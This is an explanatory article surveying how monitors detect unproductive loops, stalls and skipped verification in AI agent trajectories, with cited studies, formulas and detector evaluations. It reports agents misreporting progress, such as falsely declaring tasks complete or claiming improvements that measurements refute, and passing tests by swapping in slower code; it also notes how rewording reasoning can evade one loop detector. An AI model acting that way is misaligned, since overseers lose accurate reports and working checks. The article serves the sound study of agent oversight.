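# Detecting unproductive loops and skipped checks in the trajectories of AI agents

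## What does an agent's trajectory record, and which failures show in it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by acting, looking at the result, and acting again. Asked about a software bug, an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the tests and submits the repair, often over dozens of steps with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot replies with advice. Each action is a tool call, a short structured request such as "open this file" or "run this command" that ordinary software around the model carries out. The result, called an observation, may be the contents of a file, an error message or nothing at all, and the model reads it before producing the next call.

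The software around the model usually logs every step, and the ordered log of one run is the agent's trajectory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the instruction that started the run, and each step t consists of the reasoning rₜ that the model wrote, the action aₜ that it took and the observation oₜ that it received. Some failures appear in this sequence well before they appear in the result. The agent repeats itself, or stops getting anywhere, or hands in work that it never checked. A monitor is a program that reads trajectories and raises an alarm at such patterns.

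Other failures stay invisible for a long time because the trajectory records only what the tools returned. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose command to enter the project's directory failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent carried on as if the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The run looked normal until the first error message appeared at step 23.

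### A seven-step example

In a hypothetical run, an agent is instructed to fix a function that returns 28 days for February in leap years, and to test every change before submitting.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file | The file's contents |
| 2 | Edit the function | Change saved |
| 3 | Run the test | Fails: expected 29, got 28 |
| 4 | Edit the function | Change saved |
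| 5 | Run the test | Fails: expected 29, got 28 |
| 6 | Edit the function | Change saved |
| 7 | Submit | Run ends |

Two things look wrong. First, the test at step 5 failed with exactly the same output as at step 3, so the edit in between changed nothing that the test measures. Rerunning a test after an edit is normal and productive, and one identical failure is weak evidence of a loop, because the bug may have two causes, of which the agent has removed one. A fifth or sixth identical failure would be much stronger evidence. Second, the agent submitted its last edit without testing it. That edit may well be correct, but the trajectory doesn't show whether it is.

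If steps 4 and 5 kept repeating without effect, the run would contain a loop, which is a repetition of actions that adds no information and brings the task no closer to completion. A program needs a stricter rule to recognise one. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a run in which the agent issued a text-replacement command on the same file 183 times, without success, until it reached its cost limit.

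A stall is any stretch without progress, whether or not an action repeats exactly. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, marking the point in each run after which they saw no recovery. In 24% of the runs, the agent then spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. Each repair was plausible but based on a mistaken diagnosis. Because these repairs can all differ, a search for identical actions can miss the whole episode.

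A check is skipped when the task or a rule required a verification step and the agent did not perform it. In the example, the omission is complete at step 7. If the agent had run a test that could not have exposed the February bug, the check would have been uninformative rather than skipped. An uninformative check is harder to spot because the log does contain a check.

### What the final score leaves out

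Most benchmarks grade an agent on its result alone. SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, counts a run as a success if the final patch passes the project's tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues compare two successful runs on the same bug in the Django web framework. In one, the agent edited the file several times, repeated a failed edit, reread the code and ran a test that reproduced the bug before it submitted. In the other, the agent used a different language model, edited the file once and submitted without running any test. The two runs produced almost the same patch and received the same score.

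Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried to count successes of the weaker kind. They compared each of 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench tasks with other passing runs of the same task and scored how orderly the work had been. They classed 122 runs (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", with shares ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. "Lucky" here means that a run scored below a chosen cut-off. Of the 122, 15 belong to a category for valid but unusual solutions, where luck seems the wrong word, and another 42 reached a correct patch by brute trial and error. Only 19, under 2% of all the passing runs, were short runs with no verification stage. Those 19 are the clearest cases of success without a check, and they receive the same benchmark result as careful work.

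A failing score also doesn't show how a run failed. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, 41.7% of failed runs used up their budget of interactions, while 58.3% ended with the agent declaring the task complete when it was not. Both kinds of failure score zero, though an engineer would want to treat them quite differently.

The score also comes late. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. Once recovery was no longer possible, only 18% of the agents stopped soon afterwards, while the other 82% continued without progress. In 15% of all failed runs, the agent mainly repeated the same unsuccessful approach from then on, and these runs accounted for 29% of the wasted steps. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the exact proportions have probably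 changed.

Loops are associated with failure. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on long tool-use tasks and had the agents summarise their own history whenever it grew too long. Runs that contained a loop failed 59.5% of the time on average, against 33.4% for runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 48% and 12%. Hard tasks presumably cause both more looping and more failure, so the gap doesn't show how much failure the loops themselves cause. A loop is still a useful warning, but around four in ten looping runs succeeded, so a monitor that treated every loop as a lost run would often be wrong.

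### During the run or afterwards

A monitor can read a trajectory after the run ends, when every step and often the result are available. This suits comparing models or cleaning training data. A monitor can also read the trajectory while the agent is working. It then sees only the steps so far, but the run can still be stopped or corrected.

In the February example, a live monitor could raise an alarm at step 5, as soon as the second identical failure comes back. At step 6 there is no reason to flag the untested edit, because the agent may be about to test it. The missing test becomes a skipped check only when the agent submits at step 7. A live monitor for skipped checks therefore has to run before the submit action takes effect. The one built by Liu, Chen and colleagues does this, and blocks the submission if the agent has not validated its patch. The monitor in *TrajAD* instead runs at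 fixed intervals. When it finds an anomaly, it names the step where the anomaly began, so that the agent can return to the point just before it.

### How common these failures are

The best-known catalogue of agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it from a close analysis of 150 traces of multi-agent systems, then used it to label a larger set of 1,642 traces. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying the task. Step repetition, a design fault, made up 15.7% of all failures in the larger set. The verification faults were incorrect verification (9.1% of all failures), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), and premature termination (6.2%).

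These percentages add up to 100 across the 14 modes, so they are shares of failure labels. One run can carry several labels, so the share of runs that contained repetition may not be 15.7%. The percentages come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation and are now out of date, but the categories are still in use. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to a single agent operating a computer. It drops the modes that need two agents and keeps step repetition and missing or faulty verification. It divides step repetition into failures to replan and failures to react to feedback.

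Counts from 2026 suggest that the balance has shifted from step repetition towards verification faults. *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran several models on Terminal-Bench 2 and had GPT-5.4 pick the main cause of each failed run from nine modes close to those of MAST. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, verification faults (again including premature termination) accounted for 47% to 60% of failures, and step repetition for 0% to 7%. In a much smaller model trained for the paper, with 32 billion parameters, repetition accounted for 23%.

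The strong models also failed at verification in different ways. When Opus failed, it had usually run a check that was too shallow to catch the fault. Such weak verification caused 36% of its failures, compared with 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex tended to skip the check, and missing or incorrect verification caused 47% of its failures, compared with 20% for Opus. A monitor that only looks for missing tests would therefore be more useful with GPT-5.3-Codex than with Opus.

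Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, report similar results for terminal agents. Of the failed runs, 12.9% ended without any verification, and in 5.1% the agent issued the same command ten or more times with minor edits. Another 29.5% failed because the agent relied on a few hand-picked checks of easy cases and never ran the proper test suite. On a far smaller scale, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) attributes six of nine failures of a standard coding agent to a lack of verification. In those six, the agent submitted without checking its recent actions, which is also how the February example ended.

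So loops now seem to be a minor cause of failure in strong models, and unchecked or badly checked work a major one. But how rare loops appear depends on how they are counted. Hua and Fan and their colleagues count runs in which repetition was the main problem. Chen and colleagues count any run with at least one repeated call that returned the same observation. By that measure, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history available and in 57.3% when it had to summarise that history.

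Some of these failures are also common in successful runs. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed outages in cloud systems. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. An agent doing this work has good reason to query the same metric several times, to see whether a service is stabilising. Incorrect verification was 52% more frequent in the failed runs of Gemini-3-Flash than in its successful ones. The team calls it the strongest predictor of failure across all the models, but later in the article lists it among the faults from which agents recover. Many studies cannot compare failed runs with successful ones. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), for instance, finds that incorrect verification is one of the two dominant errors, but applies MAST only to failed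 runs.

### Four measures of a detector

Evaluating a monitor requires counts from both runs with the failure and runs without it. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 runs for skipped checks, and people have separately determined which runs contain one.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy run | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the failure, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of failing runs that trigger an alarm, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that trigger one, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure, 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of this monitor's alarms are therefore false, even though it raises no alarm on 90% of healthy runs.

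Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

If only 2% of runs skip a check, a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate has a precision of 14%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the runs are faulty is therefore a poor estimate of precision in daily use.

A "healthy" run is one without the failure that the monitor looks for, whether or not the run succeeds. If the last edit in the February example happens to be right, the run succeeds, but an alarm about the missing test is still correct. An evaluation that labels runs by their final score would wrongly count that alarm as false.

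Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a live monitor. They gave it the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, cut off at various points, and asked whether each run was already past recovery. Its precision was 82%. Its recall was 18.2% when it had only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements, and it raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of the early portions of successful runs. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the point of no return, so few alarms came in time to help. Precision was high partly because half the runs were failures. If only 5% of runs failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision closer to 40%.

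## When is repetition a loop, and how can a program recognise it?

The crudest protection against a loop is a step cap, which ends the run after a fixed number of actions, whatever they were. Most agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, provide one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists caps in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, among others. Caps limit the damage but don't identify the failure, because a run full of useful work can hit the same limit as a run that got stuck at step 10. By then the stuck run has used all its steps. The agent that tried one text replacement 183 times stopped only because it reached a cost limit.

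### Counting identical calls

A monitor can catch such a run much earlier by comparing its steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software does this with very little computation. It turns the name and arguments of each tool call into a hash, a short code that in practice differs whenever the input differs. It keeps the hashes of the 20 most recent calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. The older safeguards, which capped iterations or counted consecutive reads, were too coarse. A read counter, for example, treats opening five different files the same as opening one file five times.

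Other systems count only unbroken streaks. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent gets a reminder after five consecutive calls to the same tool with byte-identical arguments. Reading the next page of a long file changes the arguments, so it ends the streak. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires only three identical calls in a row and reports such streaks in 12.4% of one model's runs. Streaks are simple to count, but an agent that alternates between two useless commands never produces one, even though a window of 20 calls would contain ten copies of each.

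Both methods use only the agent's actions. One streak in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* consisted of the command "HEAD NORTH" typed into a terminal three times. If the program moves a character around a map, the agent might have been making normal progress, and only the program's replies could show whether it was. Similarly, an agent that runs the same test command after each of three edits has made three identical calls, so the 20-call window would flag it even if each edit removed a bug.

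### Comparing the observations as well

The best-known rule that also compares observations is in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. Its *Stuck Detector* raises an alarm when the same action produces the same observation four times in a row. It also has rules for the same action ending in an error three times, three consecutive agent messages without progress, two action–observation pairs that keep alternating, and repeated context-length errors. The detector is on by default and can end the run.

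Whether a program recognises a loop depends partly on what it counts as "the same". The detector ignores identifiers and timestamps but compares the agent's written thought along with its action, so an agent that repeats a command with freshly worded reasoning can escape detection. An earlier version of OpenHands could instead mistake different results for repetition. It compared the results of shell commands only by the command and its exit code (a number indicating success or failure) and ignored the text, so four runs of a test that failed in four different ways would have looked identical.

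Neither version would flag the two identical test failures in the February example. The agent makes edits between tests, so it never takes four identical actions in a row. The rule for alternating pairs applies only if the agent also repeats the same edit, so an agent that tries a different wrong edit each time could continue indefinitely.

Chen and colleagues drop the requirement that repeats follow one another. In their definition, each step t has a signature

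xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ),

where aₜ is the tool call, oₜ is the observation, and κ is a clean-up function that removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. Step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat, however far apart the two steps are.

Their main example comes from CodeGym, a collection of coding problems converted into tool-use tasks. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server but did not mark the one it found as visited, so the same search returned the same position twice more. Those two extra searches are repeats. The loop ended when the agent marked the server later in the run.

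Comparing observations as well as calls makes a large difference. When Qwen3-8B worked on CodeGym with a summarised history, about 35% of its steps repeated an earlier call. Three in ten of these repeats returned something new, usually because the agent had changed the environment. A detector that compared only the calls would have flagged these too.

The observation must match byte for byte, which suits CodeGym's short, regular replies better than a real terminal's output. Many test programs print how long the tests took, so two runs with the same failure rarely produce exactly the same text. A monitor for coding agents would have to remove such details before comparing observations. In CodeGym, Chen and colleagues could extract only 9% more loop examples for training when they also accepted observations that were at least 90% similar.

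### Adding the state of the files

This definition flags step 5 of the February example, because the agent ran the same test as at step 3 and got the same failure, so the two signatures match. But the second failure was informative, because it showed that the edit at step 4 had not worked. An identical observation is uninformative only if nothing relevant has changed since the last one. That was true of the server search, where the agent had not marked the server, but not of a test that follows an edit.

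The remedy is to add the state of the files to the signature. Let fₜ be a hash of all the project's files just before step t. The signature becomes

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), fₜ, oₜ).

The test at step 3 ran on one version of the function and the test at step 5 on another, so f₃ and f₅ differ and step 5 is no longer a repeat. If the agent ran the test again without editing anything, all three parts would match and the monitor would flag the repeat. It would also flag the 183 failed text replacements, since a failed replacement leaves the file unchanged.

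In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this kind of signature because an action can be useful again once the state has changed. Their agents play text games, where the state includes the agent's location, what it carries, the known condition of objects and the available actions, but not the step number or history, which change even in a loop. The monitor intervenes when the agent has executed an action twice in the same state and proposes it a third time. In one run, an agent that had put an uncooked tomato in a microwave kept examining, opening and closing the door. The kitchen kept returning to the same state, but counting consecutive repeats would have missed the loop because each action differed from the one before.

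The agent in these tests ran on Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. Working alone, it repeated state–action pairs in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 navigation tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. It failed 30, 61 and 44 of those tasks respectively, which included every failed run in the household and navigation games and all but two in the cooking game. About one successful run in eight also contained a repeat. Nearly all failed runs contained repeats probably largely because the agent was allowed 100 actions in a small world, where a failing agent can hardly avoid returning to an earlier state. An agent working on a software project can fail in many ways without doing so.

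*TIDE* (2026) defines a loop more narrowly. The environment must return to an earlier state, and the agent must then immediately repeat exactly the same cycle of actions. The first cycle doesn't count, because an agent may have to return to its starting point to learn that a path leads nowhere. Among 17 models in five environments, the highest share of actions spent in such loops was 63.3%, for the small Mistral-7B in a game about crossing a frozen lake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share never exceeded 0.2%.

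A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looped in 21.3% of CodeGym runs under Chen and colleagues' broader definition, even with its full history available. This doesn't conflict with the *TIDE* result, because Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if a call is repeated even once anywhere in it, while *TIDE* measures the share of all actions that belong to back-to-back cycles. A claim such as "strong models no longer loop" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which definition it uses.

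Adding the state can also hide a loop. Every new edit creates a new state, so an agent that makes forty pointless edits and gets the same test failure after each one never triggers the alarm. A sensible monitor for coding agents would probably keep two counts. It could raise the alarm quickly when an action and its result recur in an unchanged state, and more slowly, perhaps after five or six occurrences, when the same failure persists through a series of edits.

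Someone also has to decide what the state includes. If the hash covers log files and caches, it changes at every step and never matches an earlier one. If it covers only the project's folder, it doesn't reflect changes in a database or on a remote server. Whatever the state includes, waiting can look like a loop. An agent that rightly checks every minute whether a long build has finished gets the same reply in the same state many times.

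### How often agents loop, and what loops predict

Chen and colleagues' definition needs no human judgement, so they could apply it to thousands of runs. Summarising the history roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's loop rate. A likely explanation is that a summary can lose the record of what the agent has already done. In an experiment that supports this, the team took 300 points from recorded runs and had the model choose its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it.

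Forgetting explains only some of the repetition, though. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Summaries that listed every past action hardly reduced looping.

For the Gemini models, summarising starts only in longer runs, which loop more anyway, so it is fairer to compare runs on the same set of tasks. On that basis, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with summaries. Rates also vary widely between environments. Qwen3-8B looped in 22.4% of runs on a web-research benchmark. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the environment's own repeat detector flagged 96.5% of the model's runs, which is too many for it to be useful as an alarm.

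Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in all six models for which the team compared failure rates. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and narrowest for Qwen3-8B, which failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. This association doesn't prove that loops cause failure. Run length may explain part of it, because hard tasks take longer and a longer run has more chances to contain a repeat. The risk of a repeat at each step also rises as a run goes on. With the full history, 2.3% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps were repeats, compared with 13.9% of steps 15 to 19.

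Training that removed most loops gives a rough test of whether loops cause failure. It cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops therefore seem to be mostly a symptom of the smaller model's inability to solve the task, while they may have caused some of the larger model's failures. The test is only rough because the training also made runs much shorter.

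Chen and colleagues compared exact loops with four looser kinds of repetition. The table gives their figures for Qwen3-8B with its full history. The odds ratio is the odds of failure in runs with a pattern divided by the odds in runs without it, so a value above 1 means the pattern is more common in failed runs.

| Pattern | Share of runs | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same observation (exact loop) | 28.6% | 1.62 |
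| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Same tool, with slightly different arguments or an identical result | 75.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, observation already received | 52.3% | 0.69 |
| Arguments alternating A, B, A within three calls | 3.3% | 3.10 |

Surprisingly, the repeats in the second row, which Chen and colleagues call "productive repeats", were more strongly associated with failure than exact loops were. An agent can evidently keep getting new results without making progress. The team still settled on exact loops, because summarising increases them more than any other pattern, from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. The alternating pattern has the highest ratio but occurred in only about 30 runs, too few to rely on.

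The third and fourth rows show why loosening the definition is risky. Near-duplicate calls appeared in three quarters of all runs and were more common in the successful ones, because varying a query slightly is a normal way to explore.

### Loops that vary in wording

Exact matching still misses loops in which an agent repeats a step in different words. An agent may search for "Tesla share price today" and then for "current price of Tesla stock", and learn nothing from the second search. George, Ray and colleagues at IBM Research built a detector for such cases in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025). They tested it on a stock-market assistant in which a supervising agent passes work to a search agent and a stock-data agent.

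The team ran 525 user questions under three system prompts, which gave 1,575 runs, and labelled 57 of them as bad cycles. A run got this label if it hit the framework's recursion limit, or if a person found that the agent had regenerated information it already had. The other runs counted as healthy, including those in which the agent called the same tool repeatedly but made progress each time.

They compared four methods. The simplest counts how often each component called each other component during the run, and flags the run if any count is far enough above the average (1.4 standard deviations in the best version). This worked badly because normal work often involves one agent calling the same tool many times.

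A better structural method orders the calls by time, counts recurring sequences of three or more calls, and flags the run if any sequence recurs unusually often. Like the first method, it ignores the content of the calls, so rewording a query can't hide a loop. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a loop from the same steps carried out for three different companies.

The third method looks only at content. It converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares outputs that belong to the same parent call by their cosine similarity,

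cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A similarity above 0.85 raises the alarm.

The hybrid method combines the two better ideas by first searching for recurring sequences, then checking the similarity of the outputs only in runs where it finds them. The results below use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

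| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of calls between components | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 35% |
| Recurring call sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 8% |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 18% |
| Hybrid: sequences, then similarity | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 2% |

The similarity method found 52 of the 57 bad cycles but also flagged 267 healthy runs. Most of these false positives came from a tool that returns long series of daily share prices. Two companies' series scored as near-duplicates even when the prices differed substantially, presumably because they had the same layout, dates and field names, and the embedding captured little of the numbers. An agent that fetched two series to compare them therefore looked as if it had fetched the same one twice. Server metrics, test reports and other mostly numeric outputs in a fixed format would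 probably cause the same problem.

The hybrid flags a run only when both signals indicate a bad cycle, which removes most of the false alarms. The figures correspond to roughly 49 bad cycles found and 30 healthy runs flagged. Because the second stage can't recover anything the first one missed, recall is slightly lower than for either part alone.

The paper's abstract makes the improvement look larger than it is. It compares the hybrid's F1 of 0.72 with 0.08 for "structural" methods, but 0.08 is the score of the weaker of the two. The sequence method, which the hybrid builds on, scored 0.45 by itself, so adding the similarity check raised F1 by 0.27, which is still a substantial gain. The hybrid would probably do somewhat worse on new data, because George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these same 1,575 runs, which all come from one application and include 57 positive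 cases. Any run that hit the recursion limit also counted automatically as a bad cycle, although a simple step cap had already caught it.

*CANDID* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design for agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. A lightweight rule first compares the type of action, the screen position and the text of the command with recent actions. The rule is designed to flag too much, and a language model then checks whether the agent is really stuck. A language model might recognise that two price series belong to different companies, where an embedding does not, but each check requires an additional model call.

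### Finding possible loops before the agent runs

All of these detectors need a trajectory. Hou and colleagues instead examine the agent's program code for places where the agent could repeat itself without limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loops"), works on Python code written for any of eight common frameworks.

IAL-Scan first translates the code into a common vocabulary of model calls, tool calls, loops, retries, changes to stored data and limits. This matters because agent code often loops without a visible loop statement. A developer may only declare that a tool's result goes back to the model, and the framework does the repeating. IAL-Scan then uses the translation to build a graph of possible execution paths, and searches it for groups of steps that can lead back to themselves. It keeps the groups that an actual run could reach and that involve costly actions or a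 growing store of data.

It then checks whether an effective limit covers the whole path. A limit on an inner agent's turns doesn't help if an outer loop can restart that agent forever. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count either, since the model may never produce the output that triggers it. Finally, in doubtful cases, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the main test) reads the relevant code and can discard candidates but not add any.

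The team scanned 6,549 public repositories. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, the language model reduced them to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. Precision was therefore 91.9%, compared with 20% without the language model. All six false alarms were real loops with limits in a form the analysis did not recognise.

One confirmed case is in an NVIDIA example project for a virtual assistant. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for a real one to the conversation and calls the model again, with no cap on the number of attempts. If the model kept returning empty answers, the assistant would keep calling it, and the conversation would grow with each attempt.

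Recall is harder to establish because nobody knows how many such loops the repositories contain. The team reviewed alerts from two other methods, a coding agent and direct prompting of a language model, and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, so its recall is at most 91% and perhaps well below that. The language-model stage also adds some randomness. In two repeat runs on the same candidates, it kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases.

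A finding shows that the code permits endless repetition, but not how often this happens in use. Code that passes the scan can still produce long, useless loops. The agent with the 183 text replacements had a cost limit, so it could not loop forever, but only a monitor that read its trajectory could have stopped it sooner.

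## How can a monitor notice a stall when nothing repeats exactly?

To recognise a stall in which every step is different, a monitor needs a measure of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common approach: choose a number that should rise as the task advances, such as the count of passing tests, and declare a stall if it has not improved for k steps. If pₜ is the value after step t, the run has stalled at step t when

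max(p₁, …, pₜ) = max(p₁, …, pₜ₋ₖ).

Neither p nor k is easy to choose. On hard tasks, the agent looks idle for long stretches while it reads unfamiliar code or waits for a long computation. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, uses the term "reading demand" for the amount of text an agent reads before its first change to the source code. Reading demand varies by task, and Lewis measured it from an earlier run on the same task. A monitor doesn't have that figure for a new task, so any fixed k will be too short for some tasks and too long for others.

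A monitor can compare the agent's reasoning from one step to the next. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counts reasoning as stagnant if two consecutive steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75%, which roughly means that they share more than three quarters of their combined vocabulary. For example, one agent announced twice in a row that it was giving up. This is still a test for repetition, though a looser one, so it misses an agent that has a new wrong theory at every step. It may also flag an agent that is working through forty similar files with the same short plan for each.

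### Measures of progress

The simplest measure is whether anything has changed on disk. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a platform for research agents that checks after every turn whether the project's files or the agents' shared notes have changed. One counter tracks consecutive turns in which the agent gave an identical response and changed nothing. The platform warns the agent at three such turns and ends the run at six. A second counter tracks all consecutive turns without a change, whatever the agent wrote. It triggers a notice every fifteen turns but never ends the run, because an agent may have good reason to spend many turns reading, thinking or waiting, and a stricter rule would end some of the most expensive work.

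File changes can also hide a stall, since even a pointless edit resets the counter. The agents that Zhao and colleagues saw repairing the wrong problem were presumably changing files much of the time. Counting changed lines has the same weakness.

Lewis built a coding agent whose software checks for narrower patterns, such as repeated failures and rereading without an edit. On one Django bug, the agent repeated a call from seven turns earlier without having changed any source code, and the software prompted it to try something else. With a small context window, the full set of changes raised solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. These changes also included shortening old tool results to save space, so the stall detector's share of the gain is unknown. Lewis notes that such a detector can interrupt useful repetition.

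Newly passing tests are closer to what the task requires. Lewis measures partial success by the fraction

F = (target tests that now pass) / (all target tests),

where the target tests are those that fail before the repair and should pass after it. A patch that fixes seven of ten has F = 0.7. A pointless edit doesn't raise F, but neither does good work on a fault that blocks all ten tests, until the moment it is finished. Lewis also computes F after the run, with tests that the agent can't see. A live monitor would have to make do with the project's existing tests or those the agent wrote itself.

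A rising count of passing tests can also hide bad work. *CUDABeaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 213 broken programs for graphics processors and up to five attempts to repair each. Models often passed the tests by replacing fast, intricate code with simpler, slower code. About a third of the repairs that passed after the first attempt ran slower than the reference program, and the share ranged from 9% to 56% across models. GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the programs if speed didn't matter, but 15.5% if the result had to run at least 1.5 times as fast as the reference.

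Li and colleagues also stop a run early when successive attempts fail on the same concrete bug, which was the most common sign of stagnation in four of the models. A different error does not prove progress, so a separate rule checks for models that alternate between kinds of failure.

New information is a better measure of progress in research and debugging, where an agent may rightly change nothing for a long time. But if the measure counts every step as a gain unless it is a repeat by Chen and colleagues' definition, an agent can score well by opening one irrelevant file after another, because each file is new.

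Completed subgoals are the closest measure of real progress, but someone has to judge whether each one is complete. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how well an agent judges its own progress. They used a simulation of users, which the agent could not access, to measure whether each round of changes had helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse.

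A separate language model also judged badly, although it could read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the rounds it accepted had made the result worse. On a second task, where the work contained the evidence of success, the judge accepted no false progress. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that reading the trajectory more carefully won't reveal evidence of progress that lies outside it.

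### Learning what healthy runs look like

All these measures require a definition of progress that suits the task. A monitor can do without such a definition by learning what healthy runs look like and raising an alarm when a run departs from them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that trains on recordings of healthy runs and needs no examples of failure.

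The monitor first turns each step into a list of numbers, xₜ. The basic version uses 43 numbers: 32 encode the text of the step, 4 describe how uncertain the model was about its words, and 7 cover the type of action, its duration, the length of the output and whether there was an error. The text numbers come from a simple hash of three-character sequences, so this stage needs no language model.

The monitor then predicts the numbers for the next step. It uses an echo-state network, which has fixed random connections and keeps a fading memory hₜ of earlier steps:

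hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + α tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A[hₜ; xₜ; 1].

W and V are the random connections, α sets how quickly the memory fades, and x̂ₜ₊₁ is the prediction. Training finds only A, which turns the memory and the current step into a prediction. This is a form of linear regression and takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU, a common type of network with a trained memory.

When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the prediction. It divides the error in each number by the typical size of that error in healthy runs, squares the results and keeps the largest. It averages this largest value over several networks with different random connections, then rescales the average so that values near zero are normal. The final score, zₜ, measures how surprising the step was.

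One surprising step may be harmless, and a failing run may never contain a very surprising one. The monitor therefore uses CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a statistical method from the 1950s that adds up small deviations if they persist:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ), with S₀ = 0.

The allowance κ pulls the sum back towards zero in a healthy run. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy start doesn't offset a later failure. In the following made-up run, κ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 4, and the agent starts to go wrong at step 5.

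| Step | Surprise zₜ | zₜ − κ | Sum Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 (alarm) |

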